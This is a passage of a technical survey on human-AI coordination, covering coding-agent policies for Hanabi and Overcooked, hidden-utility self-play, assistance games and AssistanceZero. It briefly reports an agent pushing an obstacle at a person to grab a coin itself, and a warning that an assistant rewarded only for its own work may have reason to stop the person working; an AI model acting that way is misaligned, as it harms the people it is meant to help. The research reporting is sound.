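Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents the first level of the H-group rules, with worked examples, to reproduce the way Hanabi players agree on conventions beforehand. Under these rules, players normally discard the oldest card that no hint has touched, called the *chop*. A hint that includes the chop may be a request to save it, while other hints are usually requests to play a particular card. A program has to work out which card the hint is about and keep track of both meanings if both are possible.

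The table shows how the programs did in two-player games. The last two rows are for a hybrid method that combines a program with a trained network.

| Agent | Self-play | Between seeds | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable, H-group rules | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
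| Astra, no conventions given | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Astra, H-group rules | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid with Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid with Fable's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

With the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-group rules, the written conventions raised Fable's score from 14.87 to 20.25. Two copies of the bot average 21.05, so Fable's programs were nearly as good a partner as a second copy of the bot. Off-belief learning scored 5.19 because its training gives an agent no information about these rules.

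The rules also helped the programs make particular moves, such as the finesse, which gets two cards played from a single hint. In three-player games, Astra's programs completed the finesse in 32% of the situations that allowed it when they had the rules, compared with 0% without the rules and 48% for the bot.

However, the written conventions didn't reliably help with the human proxies. Fable's score with them fell from 19.34 to 18.17, while Astra's rose from 17.02 to 17.87. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The first level of the rules only partly describes the proxies' mixture of conventions. Written conventions are most useful when the partner follows them too.

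#### Combining the program with a trained network

The programs encode the conventions but play Hanabi less well than trained agents. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that updates its beliefs correctly over a long game. A network with memory can learn to do this from billions of turns of self-play, but it can't use written rules.

Their hybrid method trains such a network while nudging it towards the program's moves. It minimises

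L(w) = L_SP(w) − λ · E[ log π_w(a_code | τⁱ) ],

where w stands for the network's weights and L_SP is the usual self-play loss. τⁱ is everything that player i has seen, a_code is the move the program would make in that position, and π_w is the network's policy. The second term penalises the network for giving the program's move a low probability. If that probability is 0.9, the penalty before multiplying by λ is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.30. The researchers set λ to 0.2, so the network could still depart from the program when another move scored better.

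For Diplodocus and the human proxies, a similar term pulls the policy towards a clone of recorded human play. Here the term pulls the network towards a program based on a written description, so the method needs no recorded games. The method still depends on human knowledge, because people developed and wrote down the conventions.

The hybrid built on Astra's program averaged 21.75 with the human proxies, about two points more than off-belief learning. The same kind of high-entropy training without a program averaged 11.64. The hybrid also scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, higher than the bot scores with a copy of itself.

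With more players, the extra training didn't always help the network play with the bot. In five-player games with the bot, Astra's programs averaged 20.91 and the hybrid averaged 20.03, even though the hybrid did better with copies of itself. Self-play can apparently still make a network depart from the conventions it is supposed to keep.

### Did the models already know the games?

The models may have seen discussions of these benchmarks during training, perhaps including solutions. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking the models to name the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, draw them and explain how to coordinate in each. Astra couldn't name any and scored zero for its explanations and drawings. Fable named all six, but none of the models drew a kitchen exactly.

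Astra's results are good evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised the solutions would probably recall something about the problems. The test is less informative about vaguer knowledge, since a model may have learned useful ideas about signalling or sharing a kitchen without connecting them to a benchmark's name.

The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. When paired with partners from other runs, Astra's programs averaged 66 in Block Grid and 77 in Pipeline Cook, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 31 and 36. With their own partners in Block Grid, the self-play agents scored 90 and Astra's programs 74, so the programs' advantage there was in working with unfamiliar partners. These kitchens can't have appeared in earlier training data, but their ingredients and basic rules are familiar.

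In Hanabi, by contrast, the models clearly knew the H-group rules. Four models earned between 83% and 89% of the points for recalling them. This knowledge probably helps explain why Fable and Astra scored 14.87 and 12.09 with the Will-Hanabi bot before anyone gave them the rules. The same four models did worse at applying the rules, getting between 42% and 75% of the worked examples right.

### Do models with similar training count as strangers?

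Different companies' models are trained on much of the same public text, so they share an alphabet, programming habits and stories about cooks. Two of their programs may therefore agree for reasons that would not arise between agents trained from scratch.

This departs from the original idea of zero-shot coordination, from which Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded meaningful labels. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge from training may help, and point out that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean. Knowledge drawn from human writing could help an agent that has to work with people.

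But similar training doesn't guarantee agreement, as the cat-and-dog game showed. It can also give models shared habits that people lack. For example, two models might both number the kitchen counters from the top left and signal by putting a plate on the lowest-numbered one. They would score well together, but a human partner would see only a plate in an odd place. High scores between models therefore don't show whether people would understand the models' conventions.

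The programs that adapt during a game are less exposed to this problem, since they can learn what a partner's signals mean, but a person could still signal in a way that none of them anticipates. For example, one of Fable's cooks allows for 17 possible interpretations of its partner's behaviour, including that it carries no signal, and a person could easily mean something outside that list.

### Why weaker models do worse

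The weaker models often wrote programs that were bad at the game. In the wide test-time kitchen, Luna's programs averaged 67 with copies of themselves and 4 with each other. In Hanabi, the written conventions lowered their self-play score from 13.82 to 1.54, possibly because a half-working version of a complicated rule can do more damage than no rule.

Programming skill is only part of the explanation. Chirra and colleagues also asked models to maximise self-play alone, and found that some weaker models' self-play scores were higher than stronger models' scores with unfamiliar partners. These weaker models could write a good program for a partner they knew, but writing one that worked with an unknown partner was harder. The stronger models were better at both tasks, and they exploited private conventions more when asked only for self-play. Their compatibility in the main experiment therefore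 depended on the researchers' instructions as well as on the models' ability.

Testing and revision also helped. Revised programs scored higher between runs than first attempts in all 30 comparisons across three models and ten environments. But even with only one attempt, Astra's programs beat the best trained method in every environment except Hanabi. The older models in Hayler and colleagues' study also had only one attempt, so the stronger model accounts for much of the improvement over that study, though the explicit warning against private conventions may account for some of it.

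### What about real people?

No live people took part in the coding-agent experiments. The closest substitutes were the human proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot, which play only Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that these programs would work safely or effectively with people in the real world.

In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) recruited 60 volunteers to play Overcooked with an earlier kind of language-model agent. Their version of the game had several recipes and a chat window, where players could ask for "3 tomatoes" and later just say "one more". The agent used GPT-3.5 to interpret such requests, a smaller language model to choose the next task, and a hand-written program to move around the kitchen.

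The main difficulty was speed, because the game advances about three times a second. An agent that relied on GPT-3.5 to choose tasks took 4.16 seconds to choose a new task after a command, while the full agent took 1.07 seconds. People preferred the full agent and averaged about 116 points with it across four kitchens, compared with 81 when it lacked GPT-3.5 and 69 when it lacked the smaller model.

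The volunteers had practised with each agent before the scored games, so their partners were not entirely unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues also compared the agent only with reduced versions of itself. Their study shows that people benefit when a language-model partner responds quickly and understands what they say. It doesn't show whether such a partner is better than an agent trained by self-play or with a varied population. Programs written by coding agents avoid the delay of calling a model during play, but those tested so far can't interpret messages such as "one more".

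## What happens when the human wants something the score leaves out?

Training an agent for a known-goal game only with partners who pursue the score adds the assumption that people want nothing else. But a person can understand the scoring perfectly and still prefer to make a soup she likes or do a job she enjoys.

### The spoiled soup

Yu, Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* with a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, while a mixed soup is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that a team scores more by making onion soup.

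When the researchers trained a pool of partners for fictitious co-play in this kitchen, every partner settled on onion soup. The final agent learned from these partners, so it never practiced with anyone who cooks tomatoes. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent adds onions to her pot and ruins it. She loses the soup she wanted, and the pair loses 20 points.

Strouse and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of fictitious co-play. They wrote that the method requires a "known and fixed reward function" and that its agents are not designed to infer human preferences in general. They expected it to produce poor partners if the reward fits badly with how people approach a task. They also said that an agent's behaviour is not guaranteed to match its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare.

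### Giving artificial partners tastes of their own

Yu and colleagues' remedy, *hidden-utility self-play*, trains an agent with partners who have private reward functions. It works as follows:

1. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or putting an onion in a pot, and draw a random weight for each. A partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum R_w = Σₖ wₖφₖ, where φₖ records whether event k has just happened. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato can be worth 0, 10 or 20, and putting an onion in a pot can be worth −10, 0 or 10. The official score is also on the list, with a weight of 0 or 1, so some partners don't care about it at all.
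2. For each of 36 hidden rewards, they train two players together. One maximises R_w and the other maximises the official score, R_t. The first player becomes a candidate partner.
3. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers count how often each event happens in each candidate's games. Starting with one candidate chosen at random, they repeatedly add the one whose counts differ most from those already chosen, until they have 18.
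4. They add 18 partners that play for the official score, taken from different stages of maximum-entropy training.
5. The final agent trains with partners drawn at random from these 36. Its network has a memory, and it has to work out from a partner's moves how to respond.

When the researchers skipped the third step and kept all 36 candidates, the final agent's score with a human proxy in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to between 80 and 89, depending on the starting position.

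The final agent maximises

E[ J(π, π_w | R_t) ],

where π_w is the partner that a hidden reward produces and the average runs over the hidden rewards. The bar means that J counts points under R_t, the official score. The partner's tastes affect how she plays, but satisfying them earns the agent nothing.

Distant Tomato is a partial exception, because the researchers added hints to the agent's reward there that encouraged it to finish a tomato soup somebody else had started and discouraged it from starting one. The agent received 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and needed more, and 5 for adding a tomato where it belonged. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The researchers faded such hints to zero by the end of training in the other kitchens, but only to half strength in this one.

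### Tests with scripts, proxies and people

With human proxies, hidden-utility self-play did about as well as the best earlier method in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and slightly better in Asymmetric Advantages. All three kitchens serve only onion soup, which leaves little room for different preferences. The researchers also wrote simple programs with strong preferences, including one that only put tomatoes in pots, and kept them out of training.

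The table shows average points in Distant Tomato. The last row averages the results from the two starting positions.

| Partner | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that only adds tomatoes | 16 | 20 | 278 |
| Program that adds tomatoes and delivers soups | 178 | 180 | 235 |
| People trying to score highly | 336 | 328 | 319 |

The new agent did far better with the programs that favoured tomatoes, though the hints probably explain part of the difference. Fictitious co-play agents would have had few chances to benefit from the same hints, since their trained partners didn't start tomato soups.

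The human study had 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, and most had never played Overcooked. The researchers slowed the agents down to roughly human speed. In the first stage, people played freely with four agents for as long as they liked, then ranked the agents by how much they helped. In the second, they played 24 games and tried to score as highly as possible.

After free play, people clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked the maximum-entropy agent higher. When they played for points, the hidden-utility agent scored well above the others in Counter Circuit and in Many Orders, a kitchen with three recipes. In Distant Tomato it scored slightly below the others, but the difference could be due to chance. It was the only agent there that correctly added tomatoes to a tomato soup, which it did 1.4 times a game. But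 people who want points have good reason to make onion soup, so this skill helped them little.

Yu and colleagues treat people's feedback as the fundamental measure, because someone with unusual tastes may score poorly even with a helpful partner. But their study doesn't record what each person wanted or how much of it they got. The rankings show that people found the agent helpful, but they are weaker evidence that it served people's tastes.

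### Three onion soups or two tomato soups

*Accommodating* a partner's preferences means predicting how they will affect her behaviour and then scoring as many points as possible. *Adopting them as the goal* means trying to get her what she wants. With the same partners, an agent that adopts her preferences would maximise

E[ J(π, π_w | R_w) ],

which differs from the earlier objective only in the reward. It is also what Laidlaw and colleagues call the best response in an assistance game, with R_w as the reward that only the human sees.

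"Adopting" a person's reward can mean two things, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish. A robot can try to maximise her reward, or it can estimate her reward function and take it as its own. If she wants to eat tomato soup, the assistant should help her get some, rather than start wanting to eat it itself and compete with her for it.

The same action often serves both objectives. When a pot already contains two tomatoes, adding a third earns the points and gives the person the soup she wants. But suppose the pots are empty, the AI cooks and the person serves. In the time left, they can serve three onion soups or two tomato soups. She values a tomato soup at 20 and an onion soup at 5.

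| Plan | Official score | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Three onion soups | 60 | 15 |
| Two tomato soups | 40 | 40 |

An agent that maximises the score makes onion soup even if it knows the human's tastes perfectly, whereas an agent that adopts her preferences makes the tomato soup she wants.

Her tastes can change the first agent's plan only if they change what she does. If she serves each onion soup with probability p, the onion plan earns 60p points on average, so the agent switches to tomatoes once p falls below 2/3. The agent therefore makes tomato soup for a person who refuses to serve onion soup, but makes onion soup for someone with the same tastes who serves it anyway.

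An assistant that adopts her preferences can act on them before she refuses anything, but it may be unsure what they are. Suppose it assigns probability q to her having the tastes in the table, and otherwise she values either soup at 20. The onion plan is then worth 15q + 60(1 − q) to her on average, and the tomato plan is worth 40. The assistant should make tomato soup if q is above 4/9.

### Newer agents, same score

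Later work still trains agents to accommodate such partners. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) gives a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, a record of its last five games with a partner. It trains the transformer to predict what the best response to that partner would do, where "best" again means earning the most points. One simulated partner has a private reward that penalizes it for picking up dishes. The best response is presumably to fetch the dishes for it, so in this case playing for points also suits the partner.

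CooT averaged 68.8 points across five kitchens with unfamiliar partners of this kind, compared with 56.2 for hidden-utility self-play. But the ranking changed when four agents were tested with 36 people in Coordination Ring.

| Agent | Simulated partners with preferences | People |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Imitation of best-response teammates | 26.2 | 51.0 |
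| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 40.5 |

Hidden-utility self-play had the highest average of the four with simulated partners and the lowest with people. These results come from one kitchen with a single recipe, so they are weak evidence on whether the method helps people with strong tastes. They do suggest that random weights on game events can produce partners that differ from real people in important ways.

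*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can see only part of the kitchen by pairing them with partners who have varied preferences. Its agent learns to estimate where a hidden partner is and what she will do next. In one kitchen of Burrito, a game similar to Overcooked, it averaged 249 points with 12 such partners, compared with 142 for fictitious co-play. It also scored highest in a study with 66 people, who ranked it first more often than the two other agents they tried. But the "intention" in the title refers to the partner's movements and actions. The agent doesn't estimate which outcomes she prefers, and its reward is still the task score.

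### Why adopting the goal is harder

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) gives an example of a completed task that leaves the person with nothing. An agent and a person stand on either side of an obstacle, and their task is to get a coin. The agent pushes the obstacle towards the person and takes the coin itself. The paper proposes rewarding an agent for how much it improves a person's progress towards their own goals, compared with a baseline. It doesn't try to infer those goals accurately, so someone has to specify them.

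Observing a person's behaviour may not be enough to identify what she wants beyond the score. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium for some hidden reward. This helps when the aim is to generate varied partners, because their method can in principle imitate any person who doesn't adapt. But it also means that if a person fetches tomatoes because she misjudged the distance, some hidden reward fits her mistake. An agent that adopted that reward would help her waste time when she wanted points. The proof also allows many different rewards to explain the same behaviour.

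Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study a related ambiguity in a small simulated kitchen. A chef who blocks the pot may not care about cooking, or may dislike seeing a colleague succeed. They assume that chef i, working with chef j, maximises

rᵢ + λᵢrⱼ,

where rᵢ and rⱼ are what each chef personally wants and λᵢ is how much chef i cares about the other. A negative λᵢ describes someone who is willing to give up some of her own reward to make a colleague worse off. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, observing each chef with two different partners is enough to separate what she wants from how she feels about others.

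The researchers recorded three mildly antisocial simulated chefs working in pairs and inferred what each one wanted. They then replaced one chef with an AI that maximised that chef's estimated reward plus a chosen multiple of its partner's. With recordings of all three pairs, the partner did nearly as well as with an AI that knew the true rewards. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when all the recordings came from one pair. With an earlier inference method, putting more weight on the partner's estimated reward didn't help the partner and sometimes did harm, because the AI had misjudged what the partner wanted.

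Such mistakes are an argument for accommodation. An agent that plays for the official score may ignore what a person wants, but it can't harm her by adopting the wrong goal. The strength of this argument depends on how well the score matches what people want, which the known-goal benchmarks don't measure.

### Letting people choose the settings

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork if people can tell it what they want. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent whose reward includes adjustable bonuses and penalties for its own actions. Each delivered soup earns each player 1 point. If a person sets the agent's deliveries to "discourage", the agent loses 1 point for putting a soup in a dish and another for delivering it, so it earns more by leaving both jobs to the person.

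In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this agent. They could adjust one version's settings, see but not change another's, and neither see nor change the third's. People were most likely to choose the adjustable version for their final round. At the same score, they rated it more effective and enjoyable than the version with hidden settings. The difference in ratings was about as large as the effect of delivering one more soup.

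In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one of the agent's jobs and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as people preferring a predictable partner despite being paid a bonus for each soup. But each person had only three practice rounds with the adjustable agent in each kitchen, so some may not have known which settings scored best.

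## What carries over when the assistant does not know the goal?

When people can adjust an agent's settings, the agent doesn't have to guess what they want. In an assistance game, the assistant has to infer what people want from what they do, which changes the problem substantially.

A person wants either soup or salad, with equal probability. She begins by clearing the left or right counter, and both are equally good starts for either dish. The assistant then cooks one of the dishes. The pair earns 10 points if it is the dish she wants and nothing otherwise.

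| How the pair treats the opening move | Assistant knows the dish | Only the person knows the dish |
|---|---|---|
| She picks a counter at random | 10 | 5 |
| Both take "left" to mean soup | 10 | 10 |
| She uses "left" for soup, but the assistant takes it to mean salad | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that knows the dish can ignore her opening move, so every pair earns 10. When the assistant doesn't know the dish, the same pairs earn from 0 to 10, depending on whether they interpret the move the same way.

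Suppose self-play settles on "left means soup" in half of training runs and "left means salad" in the other half. Agents from different runs would still average a perfect 10 when both know the dish. If the assistant didn't know the dish, they would average 5, no better than guessing. Inferring a goal from someone's actions is therefore a separate coordination problem, and we can't tell from known-goal scores whether a pair has solved it.

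Trained agents have this problem in the kitchens of Gessler and colleagues in which only one cook sees the recipe. In the wide version of the test-time kitchen, self-play agents averaged 194 points with their own partners and −30 with agents from other training runs. In the five original kitchens, the lowest average with agents from other runs was 59, though the new kitchens are also harder in other ways.

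In practice, a person's first actions usually reveal more about their goal than clearing a counter does. Someone who wants soup, for example, is more likely to reach for the pot. To use this evidence, the assistant needs to know how people with different goals behave.

### The assistance POMDP

If the assistant has a complete description of what the person does for every possible goal, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), and she never departs from it, then finding the best response is a single-agent problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. Laidlaw and colleagues call this problem an *assistance POMDP* and credit the result to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others.

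The part of the state that the assistant can't see is θ, the goal. When the assistant takes action aᴿ, the shared situation changes from s to s′ with probability

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where the sum runs over the person's possible actions. Once the assistant sees what she did, it updates b(θ), the probability it gives to each goal:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

The human model πᴴ appears in both formulas. In Overcooked, the agent needed the clone only to predict how the kitchen would change. Here the assistant also uses the human model to infer the goal from each move, so an error in the model can do more damage.

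For example, suppose that in the model, people reach left 80% of the time when they want soup and 40% of the time when they want salad. Each reach to the left then doubles the odds of soup. If the assistant starts at even odds, five such reaches raise its confidence in soup to 32/33, or about 97%. But if the person reaches left because she is left-handed, her reaches give no information about which dish she wants, and the assistant's confidence is unjustified.

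Holding the human's policy fixed also removes the need to agree on a code, because the model of her already includes one. In the example with the counters, the assistant's problem is trivial if the modeled human uses "left" for soup. Solving the POMDP does not show whether the real person uses that code.

### A house that only one player can see

Even this simplified problem is hard, and earlier research on assistance games mostly used small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger environment, the *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*. Its world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds air or one of nine kinds of block. On each turn, a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The goal θ is a complete house plan that only the person can see.

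If d(s, θ) is the number of blocks the players still have to place or break to finish the house, a turn that leads from s to s′ earns

d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct block action by either player earns both of them a point, and an incorrect one loses them both a point. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked. The researchers kept some of the houses out of training to use in tests.

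There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, but houses have regular structures, so an assistant can guess a lot from a partly built one. Some kinds of help need little information. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but adding decorations requires knowing exactly what she wants.

PPO easily learns to build these houses when it is given the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues then withheld the plan and trained PPO to assist a model that imitates human builders. With a memory of the game so far, the PPO assistant built 0% of the house.

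Their explanation is that PPO has to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward depends partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. If a guess is right with probability p, acting on it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so an assistant that is right less than half the time should do nothing. Early in training, PPO's guesses are mostly wrong, so it learns to build little or nothing and gets few chances to find out when building would help. Shah argued for studying preference learning and coordination separately because of this difficulty.

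Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 versions of PPO. The best built 7.2% of the house, while the worst made so many mistakes that it set construction back by 14.4%. The best version earned reward only for its own block actions. They warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no reward for the person's work may have a reason to stop her from doing it.

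### Guess the plan, then search

The *AssistanceZero* algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires the next state and reward for each move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

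Training works as follows:

1. From the history of the game, the network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next.
2. The search tries out an assistant action aᴿ, draws a human action aᴴ from the predictions and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible plans: R̂ = Σ p̂(θ | h′) R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where the sum runs over θ and p̂(θ | h′) is the predicted probability of plan θ after these actions.
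3. The search repeats this 100 times, following sequences of actions deeper into the future. The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often.
4. The network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict how well the rest of the game will go. It also corrects its other predictions by comparing them with the person's real moves and the real plan.

The assistant never sees the plan while it plays, but the training program has the plan and can check the assistant's guesses against it. This gives the network a much clearer training signal than the score does.

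The table shows results from 1,000 games with unseen houses, in which the same clone played the person. "Human actions" counts the blocks the simulated person placed or broke.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
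| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person took 42 fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. After training, the assistant does equally well without search, so extra computation during play doesn't explain its advantage.

Training the network to predict the plan is not enough by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the same kind of goal prediction to their best version of PPO, the share of the house it built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. PPO had no way to plan with the prediction, whereas AssistanceZero's search relies on it. AssistanceZero also needs a memory of what the person has done, and in a smaller test, removing that memory cut its share from about 25% to zero.

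### Which simulated person should it train with?

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight models of the person. Two were reinforcement learning agents that built houses as efficiently as they could. Three were clones trained on recordings of people building alone, building with an expert human assistant, or both. The recordings covered only 18 games by five people. The last three used *piKL*, which searches for actions that earn more reward while staying close to what a clone would do, much as Diplodocus does in Diplomacy.

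The researchers measured how well each model predicted people's actions and how fast it built houses alone. They measured prediction by cross-entropy, which is the penalty that behaviour cloning minimises, averaged over the recorded moves, so lower is better. A value of 2 corresponds to giving the person's actual move a probability of about 14%.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy, with an assistant present | House built alone after 10 minutes |
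|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builders built much faster than humans and predicted human moves very badly. The clone predicted best but built at half the human pace, probably because its small errors compounded. piKL predicted almost as well and built at close to human speed.

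The researchers trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the efficient builders did worst. The best model for training was slightly worse at prediction than the best predictor.

The piKL model plans as though the assistant will do nothing. Its behavior-cloned part learned partly from games with a human assistant, so it may retain some habits of working with one, but the planning part never chooses a move to inform the assistant.

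### Sixteen people and a house each

For the test with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the piKL model in the table. They compared it with an assistant trained the way companies often train language models, first to predict what people do and then to imitate an expert helper. Even after the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings, this imitation assistant built only 2.9% of the house with a simulated partner, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26.0%.

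Each of 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. They didn't know which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also used significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

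Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. The person didn't need to invent a signal, because breaking a block that doesn't belong is already useful. A correction like this avoids the problem with the two counters, where nothing connects the move to the dish.

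This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can help real people with goals it has to infer. But the study was small, and the researchers gave participants a plan to follow on screen. People at home often have only a rough idea of the house they want and change their minds as they build. All the plans also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant never faced an unfamiliar kind of goal.

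### Signals that cost nothing

Training an assistant with a fixed human model works well when the person's ordinary moves reveal enough about her goal. When they don't, she has to choose a move for what the assistant will learn from it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which she can do this without losing any points.

The example uses four blocks. A person and a robot have already stacked two, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one on top and one at the side. Each correctly placed block earns a point, and each incorrectly placed block loses one.

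Suppose the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of 20%. If it assumes that she simply builds, it expects her to go to the side every time when she wants the low shape and half the time when she wants the tall one. When she goes to the side, the probability of the low shape therefore rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she goes to the top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape. Either way, a person who wants the low shape can't get it. More generally, if b is the initial probability of the low shape, her move can raise it only to 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational builder who wants the tall shape has no reason to prefer one place over the other.

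She does have a reason once she thinks about the robot. If she puts a block on top, the robot can be certain she wants the tall shape, while a block at the side leaves some risk of a mistake. So if she wants the tall shape, she should start at the top, and a robot that understands this can take a block at the side as proof that she wants the low one. She loses nothing by signalling, since the tall shape needs one block in each place and the order doesn't matter.

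Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if the moves that best inform the robot are different for every goal and none of them lowers the pair's score. The pair then does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, which is the best any pair can do. The time needed to find the policies grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of action pairs, whereas planning in a POMDP quickly becomes unmanageable.

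The soup and salad example fails the first condition. A person who just wants to get started is equally likely to clear either counter, whichever dish she wants. Her move therefore doesn't change the robot's expectations about the dish, so she has no reason to prefer one counter over the other, and further reasoning doesn't give her one. Free signals are useful only if some difference in the task suggests which signal goes with which goal.

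The result also assumes that the person reasons almost perfectly. The paper models her with a rationality parameter, and larger values make her more likely to choose the better move. Suppose the low shape has an initial probability of 20% and the robot she imagines has the paper's usual setting. If her rationality is 5, her block at the side raises the probability of the low shape to about 71%, which is enough for the robot to build it. If her rationality is 1, the probability rises only to about 31%, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. The researchers tested the method in calculations, without human participants.

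### What if she isn't signalling?

A robot that looks for signals may find them where the person didn't intend any. The table gives the average points in the four-block example when the low shape has a 20% probability and the players make no mistakes.

| | She simply builds | She signals |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assumes she simply builds | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The robot assumes she signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

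The robot that looks for signals does worse when someone who wants the tall shape happens to begin at the side, because it takes this as proof that they want the low one. If a share f of people signal, it averages 1.2 + 0.8f, so in this example looking for signals helps only if more than half of people signal.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the order of these four results holds in every common-payoff game. Call a person who simply pursues the goal *literal*, and one who chooses her moves to inform a literal robot *pedagogic*. Each kind of robot plays the best response to the matching kind of person. Then

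J(Hₚ, Rₚ) ≥ J(Hₚ, Rₗ) ≥ J(Hₗ, Rₗ) ≥ J(Hₗ, Rₚ),

where H is the person, R is the robot, and the subscripts stand for pedagogic and literal. The proof takes three short steps. Rₚ is the best response to Hₚ, which gives the first inequality. The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does, which gives the second. Rₗ is the best response to Hₗ, which gives the third. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person, and it is usually worse.

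They then used recordings of 60 people moving around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe to step on or carried a penalty. Half the people earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned points for how well another person did after watching them. A simulated robot had to infer from the recordings which colours were safe.

The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that people don't all teach in the same way. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach, and the literal model better described the rest. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a similar mixture, the pedagogic robot still did better, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

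#### Better predictions, worse guesses

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's moves didn't improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small numerical example, adapted here to a kitchen. Suppose someone records the opening moves of nine people. Of the three who want soup, two fetch a pot and one fetches a knife. Of the six who want salad, two fetch a knife and four fetch a bowl.

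An accurate model predicts that people who want salad fetch a knife a third of the time, while an inaccurate one predicts two thirds. Both predict a third for people who want the other dish. The accurate model makes the recorded moves four times as likely, but it can still be worse for inferring the goal. If the assistant starts by giving each dish a probability of one half and then sees someone fetch a knife, the accurate model keeps the probability of salad at one half. The inaccurate model raises it to two thirds, which matches the share of people fetching a knife in the recordings who wanted salad.

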